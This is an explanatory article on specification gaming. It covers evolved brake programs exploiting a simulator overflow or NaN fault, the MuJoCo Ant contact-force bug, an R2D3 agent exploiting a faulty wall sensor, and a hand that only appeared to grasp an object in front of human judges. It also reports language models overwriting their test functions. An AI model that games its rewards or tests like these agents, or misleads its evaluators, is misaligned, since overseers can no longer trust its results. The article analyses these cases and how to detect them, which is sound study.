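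Lehman and colleagues report that in the first attempt, the programs seemed to brake even heavy bombers efficiently. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. They describe a fault in how it calculated the force when the hook caught the cable. If the force was large enough, the number became too big for the memory set aside for it and overflowed to zero.

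A car's five-digit mileage counter does the same thing when it passes 99,999 and shows 00000. A 16-bit counter has 16 binary digits and can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. If the true value is *F*, the counter shows the remainder after dividing *F* by 65,536:

reading = *F* mod 65,536

A value of 65,536 therefore reads as 0, and 65,537 reads as 1.

Neither account gives the number format in Feldt's simulator, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose a 16-bit counter records the hook force in units of 10 newtons, and the limit is 360 kilonewtons. The table compares this counter with a saturating sensor, which stays at its maximum reading when the true force is higher.

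| True force (kN) | Counter that overflows (kN) | Sensor that saturates (kN) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 400 | 400, over the limit | 400, over the limit |
| 655.36 | 0 | 655.35, over the limit |
| 700 | 44.64 | 655.35, over the limit |
| 1,400 | 89.28 | 655.35, over the limit |

Because the counter overflows, a force strong enough to tear the hook off can give a lower reading than careful braking at 300 kilonewtons. If the score includes a small penalty for forces within the limit, the program that brakes violently scores better. The force does not have to be exactly 655.36 kilonewtons. Above that point, about 55% of possible forces give a reading under the limit, so random changes to a program could easily produce one.

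The saturating sensor also gives wrong readings for the three largest forces, but those readings still count as violations. However, it cannot rank them. A program that reduces the force from 1,400 to 700 kilonewtons gets no better score, and one already at the ceiling can brake harder without a larger penalty. Saturation becomes as dangerous as overflow if the ceiling is below the limit, because a sensor that stops at 300 kilonewtons could never report a breach of a 360-kilonewton limit.

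### An overflow or an invalid number

Feldt (2002) described the fault in his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, sixteen years before the collection of anecdotes appeared. He writes that the programs returned "not-a-number" at a crucial step, which the simulator did not handle correctly. This let the programs reach the goal "without expending any energy".

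Not-a-number, or NaN, is a special value for the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. Testing whether NaN is greater or less than a number always gives false. If the simulator imposed a penalty when "force > limit" was true, a force of NaN would incur no penalty. If it continued the landing while "speed > 0" was true, a speed of NaN would end the landing immediately, as though the aircraft had stopped. A program could then do best by returning NaN when the aircraft was near the target distance, which may be why the thesis mentions a crucial step. Feldt does not give the code, so this is a reconstruction.

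The thesis is probably the more accurate account. Feldt wrote it about five years after the event, while the retelling, which he co-wrote, came out more than twenty years after. The 1998 paper also fits the thesis better. The evolved programs used floating-point numbers, and the simulator was written in Java. When a floating-point number overflows in Java, it becomes infinity rather than returning to zero. Infinity is greater than any limit, so an ordinary check would catch it. Java's whole numbers do roll over, but there is no evidence that the simulator stored forces as whole numbers.

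Another problem with the overflow account is that a force of zero cannot stop an aircraft. Under that account, the programs could have scored well only if the simulator used one value to calculate the motion and another to calculate the penalty. The NaN account does not require separate values.

Both accounts could still describe parts of the same fault. An enormous brake pressure can overflow to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN. If the simulator started the maximum force at zero and replaced it only when a larger value appeared, NaN would never replace it, and the recorded maximum could stay at zero. This conjecture would explain why someone remembered both an overflow and a reading of zero.

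The two accounts imply different kinds of gaming. In the overflow account, the instrument fails to measure extreme forces correctly, and the program exploits this by braking as violently as possible. In the NaN account, the program breaks the calculation by sending the simulator a value that corresponds to no braking at all, which is closer to the storeroom cart shaking its switch loose. Only the overflow account supports the popular moral that the worst possible landing received the best score.

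The retelling differs from the published experiment in smaller ways too. Lehman and colleagues place the system on an aircraft carrier, while Feldt's papers place it on a runway. The published mass limit of 25,000 kilograms is far below the weight of a modern heavy bomber, so either the retelling describes the aircraft loosely or the first attempt used a different range of masses.

### Finding and repairing the fault

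The exploit was so effective that every program in the population soon used it. The high scores showed that something was wrong, and Feldt writes that he then easily found the fault by tracing one program's landing through the simulator. He corrected it, checked the rest of the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

He does not say what the correction was. One way to keep NaN from avoiding the penalty is to reverse the test, so that a program passes only if "force ≤ limit" is true. NaN fails that test as well, so the program gets the penalty. Reversing the test would not catch a force that had rolled over to zero. Fixing that requires either arithmetic that saturates or a larger number format, though a larger format would not solve the NaN problem.

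According to the overflow account, the simulator's measurement of hook force was faulty. The repaired simulator did register excessive hook forces, which were one of the main causes of failure in the published results. In contrast, Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, examined 400 evolved programs and found that none had exceeded the cable limit. He took this as a hint that the cable might be stronger than necessary and that a cheaper one would do.

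That may be right, but a broken check would also report no violations, as happened in some walking benchmarks whose contact penalty was always zero. Before buying a weaker cable, an engineer would be wise to simulate a violent stop and see whether the check responds.

Feldt left the exploit out of the 1998 paper, though he warns there that the evaluation software must be free from errors, because it judges every program and is therefore a single point of failure. He describes the exploit in the thesis, where he quotes the computer scientist Peter Bentley's complaint that such bugs are "never reported in any publication". The only other published description probably has the cause wrong.

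### Evolution as a software tester

The episode gave Feldt the idea of using evolutionary search to find faults on purpose. An ordinary search for a high score exposes only the errors that improve the score. If the brake simulator had exaggerated the hook force at certain speeds, the programs would have learned to brake more gently there, and nobody would have had a reason to look for a fault. A training run without suspicious scores is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is correct.

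Feldt's tool, WiseR, rewards novelty instead. It builds tests for a piece of software from small fragments of code, runs them, and favours those that differ from earlier tests. It scores them using a weighted sum of several measures of difference. At the start, a result of a new type has a weight of 5, a new result value 3 and a new input value 1. The weights then shift according to which tests the developer chooses to examine. The developer looks at the unusual cases and decides whether the software behaved correctly, so the tool does not need a definition of correct output.

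In a case study, Feldt applied WiseR to a short routine meant to return the largest item in a list. He had deliberately made it skip the last item. The search first found that the routine failed on an empty list, a case its specification did not cover. The search then produced a list of two numbers, −196,424,314 and 837,355,386, for which the routine returned the smaller one. Later tests showed that the routine also failed on lists that mixed numbers with text.

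The demonstration is modest because random tests would have found the planted bug quickly. The bug shows up whenever the largest item comes last, which happens in about half of all random two-number lists. Feldt did not compare his method with random testing, partly because it was unclear how much information a random search should be allowed to use. He also warns that many automatically generated tests can create a false sense of security if they cover only a small part of what the software might encounter.

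Lehman and colleagues write that researchers later recognised Feldt's work as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to problems such as testing. His thesis cites an earlier project, from 1996, that used a genetic algorithm to generate inputs that would exercise every branch of a program. It also describes a more demanding trial by Nigel Tracey and colleagues, who used search to find inputs that triggered exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program, in a real safety-critical system.

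## The walking benchmarks whose contact penalty was always zero

In Ant and Humanoid, two standard reinforcement learning tests, every contact force read as zero with certain versions of the physics simulator, even when the robot was standing on the ground. As a result, the contact penalty in the reward formula was always zero. The agents did not cause this fault, whereas Feldt's brake simulator gave wrong scores only when a program sent it extreme or invalid values. There is no documented case of an agent exploiting the missing penalty.

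### Two robots and what they earn

Ant and Humanoid belong to Gym, a library of training tasks that OpenAI introduced in 2016. They run on MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics simulator. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, estimates that hundreds if not thousands of academic papers have used the MuJoCo tasks.

The Ant is a four-legged robot 75 centimetres tall. Twenty times per simulated second, the agent chooses the torque, or turning force, at each of eight joints. An episode, meaning one attempt, lasts up to 1,000 of these steps and ends early if the torso drops below 0.2 metres or rises above 1 metre. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page gives the reward for each step:

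reward = healthy reward + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

With the default weights, this becomes

reward = 1 + *v* − 0.5 × Σ*a*² − 0.0005 × Σ*f*²

The 1 is the healthy reward, which the robot gets for keeping its torso within the permitted heights. The *v* is its forward speed in metres per second. The *a* values are the eight torques, each between −1 and 1, and the *f* values are the contact forces, which the program clips to the same range. A force of 30 newtons therefore counts as 1.

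MuJoCo describes the contact on each body with six numbers, three for force and three for torque. Gym's *Ant* page lists 14 bodies (the ground, the torso and three links for each leg), which makes 84 values. The program uses these values to calculate the contact cost and also includes them in the agent's observations. The other 27 of the 111 observed values describe the robot's position and movement.

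### Why the field was empty

In June 2019, pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 of the 111 values, which hold the contact forces, were always zero. A short test program ran the Ant with up to 100,000 random actions and printed the overall size of those 84 values at each step. Since the robot was touching the ground, pratikac reasoned, some of the forces should have been above zero.

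Another user in the thread, AlexanderGri, found the same fault in Humanoid and traced it to MuJoCo 2.0, released on 1 October 2018. Gym read the forces from a field called cfrc_ext, which the function mj_rnePostConstraint fills. Older versions of MuJoCo ran this function by default. According to MuJoCo's changelog, version 2.0 runs it only when the robot model includes a sensor that needs the result, though a user's program can still call it directly. Gym's models had no such sensor and Gym did not call the function, so it read a field that had not been filled.

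The list gives no reason for the change, but saving time is a likely one. The same part of the list describes optimisations that made simulating large models up to 40% faster, partly by skipping calculations where possible.

The robot still stood and walked normally because MuJoCo calculates the force at each point of contact as part of the physics, and the field only adds up those forces for each body afterwards. In *Clarification on Why cfrc_ext Remains Zero Despite Nonzero Contact Forces*, a MuJoCo user later reported a force at one contact with components of about 276, 145 and −2, while the field was zero for every part of the robot. The cause may have been different in that case.

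The zeros in the empty field were easy to miss because zero is also the correct reading for a robot in mid-air. If MuJoCo had filled the field with not-a-number (NaN) instead, the Ant's reward would have become NaN at the first step, and anyone training on it would have noticed.

### From a downgrade to a repair

AlexanderGri suggested adding force sensors to the robot models or calling the missing function from Gym. A Gym contributor, christopherhesse, preferred to go back to the older simulator, and Gym's installation requirements were changed to specify it in November 2019. AlexanderGri had objected that this would cut users off from new features such as deformable objects. christopherhesse replied that the restriction applied only to Gym's own MuJoCo tasks, which "don't really work with mujoco 2.0 anyway".

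Users could override the requirement, and some still considered the issue unresolved. In a second thread, *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, one user pointed out that contact forces were part of the reward and should not change between supported versions of the software. A workaround posted there gave the same rewards as the old simulator in one user's test.

Users were still running into the fault in February 2022. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, JamesKCS (2022) reported running 10 million random steps on MuJoCo 2.1.0, and every contact value was zero. JamesKCS had avoided the older simulator, believing it required a paid licence. Another user explained that a free licence was now available, and the forces appeared with MuJoCo 1.5.

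Later that year, Gym released version 4 of the tasks, which used a new connection to MuJoCo. The Ant could now receive the contact forces, but only if the user turned on the `use_contact_forces` setting. According to the release notes for Gym 0.24.0, including the forces had produced "significantly worse performance". With the setting off, the Ant had 27 observations and no contact cost.

The comparison behind that decision was flawed. According to a bug report reproduced in Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, the two sets of runs used different reward functions, because switching on the forces also switched on the penalty. In December 2022 the maintainer rodrigodelazcano agreed, apologised and promised new experiments. The penalty alone could have lowered an unchanged gait's score by at most 42 points per episode, as calculated below. A much larger drop would need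 another explanation, such as the 84 extra inputs making the task harder to learn.

Version 4 of Humanoid had a different problem. The current edition of the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page states that a bug makes the contact cost always 0 in this version, and its version history says the term had been removed. An older edition stated that version 4 no longer had the contact-force fault, which may have been true of the robot's observations but was misleading about the reward.

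The Farama Foundation announced version 5 on 4 October 2024, six years after the release of MuJoCo 2.0. The new version includes the contact penalty by default in both tasks. It also removes the six contact values for the ground, which are always zero even when the simulator works correctly, leaving 78 contact values. The Farama Foundation reports 5–7% faster training with one common algorithm, apparently from removing constant inputs like these. That figure does not measure the effect of restoring the penalty, and the announcement refers readers to two GitHub issues for that.

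### How much penalty was missing

For the Ant, the largest possible contact cost is easy to calculate. Each of the 84 values can contribute at most 1 after squaring, so the limit per step is

84 × 1² × 0.0005 = 0.042

The maximum contact penalty is 4.2% of the healthy reward. Over a full episode it comes to 42 points, compared with 1,000 for staying healthy and the 6,000 that Gymnasium lists as the task's reward threshold. An Ant could make up for it by walking 4.2 centimetres per second faster. The control cost can reach 4 points a step, almost a hundred times the maximum contact penalty.

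In practice the contact penalty is even smaller, with a maximum of 0.039 when the six values for the ground are excluded. When JamesKCS ran a million random steps on the older simulator, only 54 of the 84 values ever differed from zero, which would limit the penalty to 0.027. That lower limit comes from a single run, and a trained robot might touch the ground in other ways.

The clipping also makes the penalty, even when it works, a poor measure of how hard the robot steps. The Ant weighs 911 grams, so under normal gravity each of its four feet carries about 2.2 newtons when it stands still, which is already above the maximum reading of 1. Stamping ten times as hard would not raise the reading for the vertical force on a foot. The penalty mostly reflects how many parts of the robot are touching something and in how many directions the forces act.

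*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, MushroomRL's version of the task, uses the same formula, with the same clipping and weight of 0.0005, but measures only the force between the torso and the floor. Its contact penalty, which is off by default, is therefore at most 0.003 per step, and the feet contribute nothing to it.

Humanoid uses the same four terms with different weights:

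| Setting | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy reward per step | 1 | 5 |
| Weight on forward speed | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight on squared torques | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight on squared contact forces | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| Cap | Each force value between −1 and 1 | Total contact cost at most 10 |
| Largest possible contact cost per step | 0.042 | 10 |

The two editions of the Humanoid page give different formulas for the capped contact cost. The current edition caps the sum of squared forces before multiplying by the weight, which would limit the cost to 0.000005 a step. The older edition applies the cap after the multiplication, which gives a limit of 10. The older order is almost certainly right, because the current page's list of settings describes the cap as applying to the contact cost, and if the cap came before the multiplication, a single force of 3.2 newtons would reach it.

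Because Humanoid does not clip the individual forces, the cost rises with the square of the impact. Suppose the robot weighs 40 kilograms and stands evenly on two feet, so that each carries 196 newtons. Ignoring torques and sideways forces, the cost is

(196² + 196²) × 0.0000005 ≈ 0.04

This is less than 1% of the healthy reward. If the robot lands on one foot with a force of 2,000 newtons, the penalty is 2, and at about 3,200 newtons it cancels the healthy reward. The missing penalty would therefore have made little difference to a gentle walk but could have mattered for a robot that landed heavily. The threads contain no measurements of how hard trained Humanoids landed.

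### Were the published results still comparable?

Users disagreed about what the fault meant for research. pshvechikov, one of the first to reply in pratikac's thread, called it a severe bug that could mislead researchers and invalidate comparisons with earlier papers. DanielTakeshi asked whether anyone could still trust results from the affected tasks. tarod13 said that algorithms could still be compared if they were tested on the same version of MuJoCo, but not across versions. tarod13 also suggested that the newer version might even be harder because the agent received less information.

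DanielTakeshi then described how a false ranking could arise. Algorithm X beats its rivals on MuJoCo 1.5. Later, algorithm Y beats X on MuJoCo 2.0 and takes the lead, although X would still win on 1.5. Testing both on the same version, as tarod13 recommended, shows which is better on that version, but not which is better on the task as its designers intended. Comparing Y with X's old published score, without rerunning X, is even less reliable.

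"Ant-v2" could run on either version of the simulator, so a reader needed both the task's version number and the simulator's to know whether the contact values were real. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) and *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) both warn about this and report results from MuJoCo 1.5.

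By the calculation above, subtracting the correct penalty from the Ant's scores afterwards could not change the order of two algorithms whose average scores differed by more than 42 points. But the agents had also trained without the penalty or the 84 observations, and there is no similar limit on how much that could have changed what they learned. The evidence on whether the missing information helped or hurt them is poor. tarod13 expected its absence to make the task harder, but agents performed better without it in Gym's flawed comparison.

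Researchers still use version 4. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) lists 27 inputs for its Ant, which is the number without contact forces. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a contact cost in its reward formula for Humanoid-v4, where that cost is always 0. A reader who relied on the formula would think the robot had trained with a penalty for hard contact.

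### A dead sensor and a safety limit

The Ant's contact reading was the same whatever the robot did. The penalty was always zero, so training maximised the rest of the reward as if the designers had deleted it. An Ant might stamp if stamping made it faster, but no movement could lower its contact reading, whereas the Roomba could lower its bump reading by changing which way it drove. The fault in the Ant's contact reading therefore does not count as specification gaming, even if some robots did tread more heavily because of it.

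A dead channel can still do serious damage if it feeds a safety limit. *CRAX* (2026) includes an Ant task with a real limit, in which the robot incurs cost for exceeding a set speed and may incur at most 25 per episode on average. Its cost comes from speed, so the contact fault does not affect it. The researchers trained the robot with PPO-Lagrangian, a method that adjusts the weight on the cost during training. A simplified version of the adjustment is

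new weight = max(0, old weight + *k* × (measured cost − limit))

where *k* sets the size of each adjustment. If the robot exceeds the limit, the weight rises and the robot learns to be more careful. If it stays under the limit, the weight falls. In the experiments, the cost settled into oscillating around 25 while the reward approached 3,000.

Suppose a designer limits hard contacts to 25 per episode and counts them using the dead channel. The measured count is always 0. With a starting weight of 1 and *k* at 0.01, the weight falls by 0.25 at each adjustment and reaches zero after four, after which nothing discourages hard contact. A careful gait might earn 2,500 points with 20 hard contacts, and a stamping gait 3,000 points with 400. Training would favour stamping, and every episode would be logged as within the limit. Lowering the limit to 1 or 0 would change nothing in the log, because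 a count of 0 meets any sensible limit.

As with Feldt's cable check, the designer can test the channel by causing a contact on purpose. This is easy with the Ant, which starts each episode slightly above the ground and drops, so a working force channel should respond almost immediately. pratikac's program exposed the fault with only random actions, and anyone could have run it before training. The same test would not have caught the Roomba's problem, because a knock on the front bumper would have registered correctly.

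## The simulated wall sensor that stayed on without contact

In Wall Sensor Stack, a simulated task from the AI company DeepMind, a door is supposed to stay open only while a block touches a sensor on the wall. The sensor responded correctly to contact, but it could stay on after contact ended, and an agent learned the precise kind of press that caused this. Touching the sensor on purpose would not have revealed the fault, although the same test would have exposed the dead contact channel in Ant.

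### Two blocks, a sensor and a door

*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) includes this task among eight designed to be very hard to solve by trial and error. The agent starts in a small room with two blocks. The next room contains a large apple, which earns the reward and ends the episode. The agent can open the door between the rooms by holding a block against a sensor on the wall, but it has to let go of the block to go through. The intended solution is to stack the blocks so that one rests against the sensor, and then walk to the apple.

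The agent receives a colour image of the room, 96 by 72 pixels, and a few measurements, such as the force its invisible hand applies to an object. Its 46 possible actions include turning a held block and moving it nearer or further away, and many movements have coarse and fine versions. The positions of the agent, the blocks and the sensor change between episodes, so a memorised sequence of movements would not work.

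Three people recorded 100 demonstrations of Wall Sensor Stack, all using the intended method, and averaged 8.6 points. The apple is probably worth 10 points, since the demonstrators succeeded at another of the eight tasks 54% of the time and averaged 5.4 points on it. If so, they reached the apple in about 86 of their 100 attempts at Wall Sensor Stack.

### Learning from play and from people

The agent, R2D3, learned from these demonstrations and from its own play. 256 copies of it played at once and stored their experience in a shared memory, while a second memory held the demonstrations. The learning program repeatedly drew batches of 32 short sequences from the two memories. The demo ratio set the probability that each sequence came from a human demonstration. The researchers tried four ratios, and the best on this task was 1/256, or about one human sequence in every eight batches.

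R2D3 used a form of Q-learning, a relative of the Sarsa method in Vamplew's Lego robot. In simplified form, each update moves the estimate of future reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*), towards

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + *γ*³*r*₄ + *γ*⁴*r*₅ + *γ*⁵ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*\*)

The five *r* values are the rewards from the next five steps, *s*′ is the situation after them, and *a*\* is the action that currently looks best there. Sarsa would instead use the action the agent takes next. The discount *γ* was 0.997, so a reward loses 0.3% of its value for each step of delay.

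The program applied the same formula to human and agent sequences. R2D3 could therefore learn from a demonstration that stacking leads to an apple, but it received no reward for acting like a person.

### A contact that did not end

The sensor should have computed a simple function of the current state of the room:

active = 1 if a block is touching the sensor, otherwise 0

Gulcehre and colleagues report that the agent could keep the sensor active without contact "by pressing the key [the block] against it in a precise way". The sensor's output must therefore have depended not only on contact but also on earlier events or the block's exact position. The paper does not describe the faulty code, but two common designs could produce this behaviour.

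In the first, the sensor switches on when contact begins and off when the program registers that contact has ended, so it stays on if the program misses the ending. In the second, the program checks whether a block is inside a zone slightly larger than the sensor, so a block left very close to the sensor would count as touching it. The table shows how the two faults would differ.

| Situation | Correct sensor | Missed ending | Oversized zone |
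|---|---|---|---|
| Block touching the sensor | On | On | On |
| Ordinary press, block then dropped | Off | Off | Off |
| Precise press, block left just short of the sensor | Off | On | On |
| Precise press, block then carried across the room | Off | On | Off |

The simulation could plausibly miss the end of contact because it does not run continuously. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020) explains that DeepMind built these tasks in Unity, a commercial game engine that advances the world in separate frames, by default 33 milliseconds apart. A block moving at 3 metres per second travels about 10 centimetres in that time, so the program never calculates the moment it leaves the wall. Other simulated agents have exploited such gaps. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes evolved creatures that sank into the floor between two time steps without the simulator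 detecting the collision, then gained free energy when it pushed them out again.

Under either explanation, the faulty sensor would give the same reading as a working one for almost every movement of a block. A tester who touched the sensor, let go and watched the door close would have concluded that it worked. Feldt's brake simulator also had a fault but gave normal results for ordinary inputs.

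### How an agent could find such a narrow fault

R2D3 trained for at least 10 billion steps. If its episodes were about as long as the human ones, which averaged 521 frames, it trained for about 19 million episodes. If the precise press happened by accident in one episode in a million, it would occur about 19 times during training, but the chance of seeing it in 100 demonstrations would be about 1 in 10,000.

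The training method also made accidents more likely and gave them more influence. The 256 copies took random actions at different rates, from about 1 action in 1,500 to 2 in 5, so some would have handled the blocks very erratically. The program also replayed a sequence more often if its result differed greatly from what the agent had predicted, as an unexpected apple would have.

Once the agent had found the exploit, it probably had little reason to look for another method. The researchers do not report how long the exploit took, but Wall Sensor, a simpler task in the same suite, gives a rough idea. In that task a single touch opens the door, and people needed an average of 280 frames. At two frames per action, that is 140 actions, compared with about 260 for stacking. With the discount of 0.997 per action, a 10-point apple is worth 6.6 points at the start of a 140-action episode and 4.6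 at the start of a 260-action one. If the exploit was nearly as quick as a single touch, an agent that knew how to do both would have preferred it to stacking.

In the main experiment, scores on Wall Sensor Stack rose in only one of five training runs and stayed flat in the other four. This probably explains why the main text leaves the task out of its list of tasks where R2D3 beat the average demonstrator, while the appendix includes it and describes the scores as superhuman. One run at 10 points and four at zero average 2, well below the human 8.6, but the successful run alone could have beaten the demonstrators.

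The scores did not show whether the agent had stacked the blocks or used the exploit. The researchers counted an agent as successful if it collected the large apple in at least 75% of its last 25 episodes, and they credit R2D3 with learning six tasks, including Wall Sensor Stack. A score above the human average was not suspicious either, because R2D3 beat people legitimately in Baseball, where the agent must knock a ball off a stand with a stick. The keyboard and mouse controls made it awkward for people to turn the stick. Gulcehre and colleagues do not say how they noticed the exploit, though anyone watching the agent would have seen that it never stacked the blocks.

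### The same agent with a repaired sensor

After finding the bug, the researchers fixed it and trained the agent again. This time it learned to stack the blocks.

The second experiment showed that R2D3 could learn the intended solution, stacking, although in the original environment it had learned an exploit that also earned the reward. Few accounts of specification gaming include this experiment. Without it, the first result could mean that R2D3 was unable to learn stacking and could reach the apple only through the exploit.

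It is less clear whether R2D3 chose the exploit over stacking, because it may have found the exploit first and never stacked the blocks. Training would then have reinforced the only successful method it had found, even if stacking would have earned just as much reward. To test this, someone could take the agent that had learned to stack, return it to the room with the faulty sensor, and continue training. If it switched to the exploit, the higher reward would be a better explanation than the order of discovery.

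Gulcehre and colleagues also report little about the rerun. They published a video but do not describe the repair or say how many runs they did, how many succeeded or how long the runs took. Their statement that they "verified the agent can learn" stacking could mean one success in many attempts. That would show the agent could learn the task, but it would be little evidence of how reliably repairing a sensor produces the intended behaviour.

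A later experiment with a language model provides such figures. *Steering RL Training* describes training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems. In one version, the model could replace the function that tested its code with one of its own. The researchers ran each version three times, then evaluated the models on problems where the loophole was available. Models trained with the loophole gamed the tests about 79% of the time, compared with about 0% for models trained without it.

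Other researchers later used the same eight tasks. In *BYOL-Explore*, Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022) used no demonstrations and gave their agent extra reward for reaching situations it had failed to predict. It beat people on four of the tasks, not including Wall Sensor Stack. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports better-than-human performance on six of the eight. A high score on Wall Sensor Stack is hard to interpret without knowing whether the task used the faulty sensor or the repaired one. Ward and colleagues recommend packaging each environment with everything it needs to run, partly so that researchers can still use older versions, which would make it possible to check which sensor was used.

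### Why good demonstrations did not prevent the exploit

The demonstrations showed that stacking led to the apple, but no demonstrator had pressed a block in the precise way the exploit required, so R2D3 had no example of that movement being penalized or abandoned. It had to learn the movement's value from its own experience, in which the movement led to an apple.

The demonstrations may even have helped the agent find the fault. R2D2, an existing agent equivalent to R2D3 without demonstrations, never earned a positive reward on any of the eight tasks, so it did not find the exploit either. After half a billion steps in Baseball, neither agent had earned anything in the test episodes, but R2D3 had learned to pick up the stick and raise it, while R2D2 rarely touched it. There is no such comparison for Wall Sensor Stack, but the demonstrations probably also led the agent to carry blocks to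 the sensor and press them against it, and it had to be at the sensor to discover the fault.

Relying more on the demonstrations would not have been an easy fix, because R2D3 did worse across the suite with higher demo ratios. An agent trained by behaviour cloning, which only imitates the demonstrations, learned none of the eight tasks, probably because 100 examples covered too few of the possible rooms. A designer could penalise the agent for departing from what people did, but that would also discourage improvements such as its better handling of the stick in Baseball. Gulcehre and colleagues consider the ability to outperform the demonstrators a desirable property of their method, and mention the exploit as an example of a strategy the demonstrators did not know.

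*Specification Gaming Examples* includes another agent that learned from a demonstration. In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen trained it on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a single recorded game, and it unexpectedly learned to make a key reappear. The list attributes this to a flaw in the emulator, the software that runs the old game on a modern computer, but adds that it may be a deliberate feature of the game. This makes the case weaker evidence than Wall Sensor Stack, where the designers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

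Training a language model can make gaming more common even when all the training examples have good outcomes. ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, using a form of context distillation, in which a model trains on answers written under instructions it no longer sees. The tendency came from the training examples themselves. R2D3's demonstrators, by contrast, used the right method and got the right result, and the agent found the exploit through its own play.

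The demonstrations could have been more useful for checking the agent's behaviour. Whenever a demonstrator walked through the door, one block was presumably resting on the other. A program that read the simulator's record of positions could have flagged every apple an agent collected without a stack. A person would still have had to watch the flagged episodes, because some might have contained a legitimate solution that nobody had thought of.

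## The simulated gripper that seemed to human judges to hold an object

In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, an agent misled the people watching it, whereas anyone watching DeepMind's agent could have seen that it never stacked the blocks. The OpenAI agent controlled a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, where, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it "only appeared to be grasping it".

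The agent's reward came from people's judgements of short video clips. The camera showed the scene correctly, but the judges misread what they saw.

### Learning from pairs of clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method, which suits tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily define, such as a backflip. OpenAI reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for a simulated backflip, and that the resulting flip was less elegant than the one an agent learned from under an hour of human judgements.

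Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, at first randomly, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Every so often, the program shows a person two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell". The program also fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the choices so far. The agent's reward at each step is the number that the reward model predicts, and the agent never receives the choices directly.

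The reward model is linked to the choices by a formula for the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

*R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The probability depends only on the difference between them. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The program adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards any pair marked "can't tell".

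Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that an answer is random. This assumption accounts for mistakes that go either way. But if every judge mistakes the same pose for a grasp, their agreement looks like reliable information.

People see only a small part of what the agent does. For the backflip, a person compared about 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips. That is 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of the roughly 70 hours of experience the agent gathered. The reward model scores the rest, so a mistaken judgment can affect the reward for many similar moments that nobody watches.

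### Why one camera was not enough

A camera projects each point of a scene along a straight line. If a point is a distance *x* to the side of the camera's axis and a distance *z* in front of the camera, its position in the image is

*u* = *f* × *x* / *z*

where *f* is a constant that depends on the lens. Doubling both *x* and *z* leaves *u* unchanged, so every point along a line of sight lands on the same spot in the image. The position of that spot therefore cannot show how far away the point is.

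By similar triangles, a nearby hand can also hide an object larger than itself:

width hidden = hand width × (object's distance / hand's distance)

A hand 10 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres from the camera can hide an object up to 20 centimetres wide at a distance of 1 metre.

To pass for a grasp, the hand must also look about the right size, which is easy if it stays fairly close to the object. OpenAI gives no dimensions, but suppose the hand and the object are both 8 centimetres wide, and the object is 1 metre from the camera and appears 40 pixels wide. The hand would also appear 40 pixels wide at that distance, and about 44 if it hovered 10 centimetres nearer the camera, so a judge would have to notice a 4-pixel difference. If the camera were 2 metres away and zoomed in to keep the object the same size in the image, the difference would shrink to about 2 pixels.

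Someone who knew the hand's exact size could use its width in the image to calculate its distance from the camera. Shadows and movement can help too, and lifting is an especially good test because an object stays behind if the hand isn't holding it. But a short clip of a motionless hand gives no such evidence, and the contractors who rated clips for Christiano and colleagues averaged only 3 to 5 seconds per answer.

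Depth was hardly a problem in those experiments. All the simulated robots except the four-legged Ant, seven of the eight, move in a flat plane, so a camera facing that plane loses almost nothing. The researchers did have to account for other things judges could not see. They removed the usual penalty for large torques because torque is invisible in a video, and they told contractors that an upright pendulum in view was better than one off the side of the screen. A similar rule for the hand could have been to prefer clips that showed fingers on both sides of the object.

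### How a false grasp earns reward

The judges' mistake could affect the agent's reward, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each clip shows the hand missing the object, hovering in front of it or holding it, and the reward model gives a miss a total reward of 0. If judges prefer hovering to a miss in 90% of comparisons, the formula gives hovering a total reward of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If they cannot tell hovering from a real grasp, the grasp also gets 2.2.

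But hovering is much easier than grasping. Suppose the agent hovers successfully in 90% of attempts and grasps successfully in half, and that a failed attempt at either looks like a miss. Hovering then earns 2.0 on average, while trying to grasp earns only 1.1. The last column of the table shows how reliable the agent's grasps must become before trying to grasp earns more on average.

| Judges' choices | Reward for hovering | Reward for grasping | Grasp success rate needed |
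|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell hovering from grasping | 2.2 | 2.2 | Above 90% |
| Prefer the real grasp 60% of the time | 2.2 | 2.6 | Above 76% |
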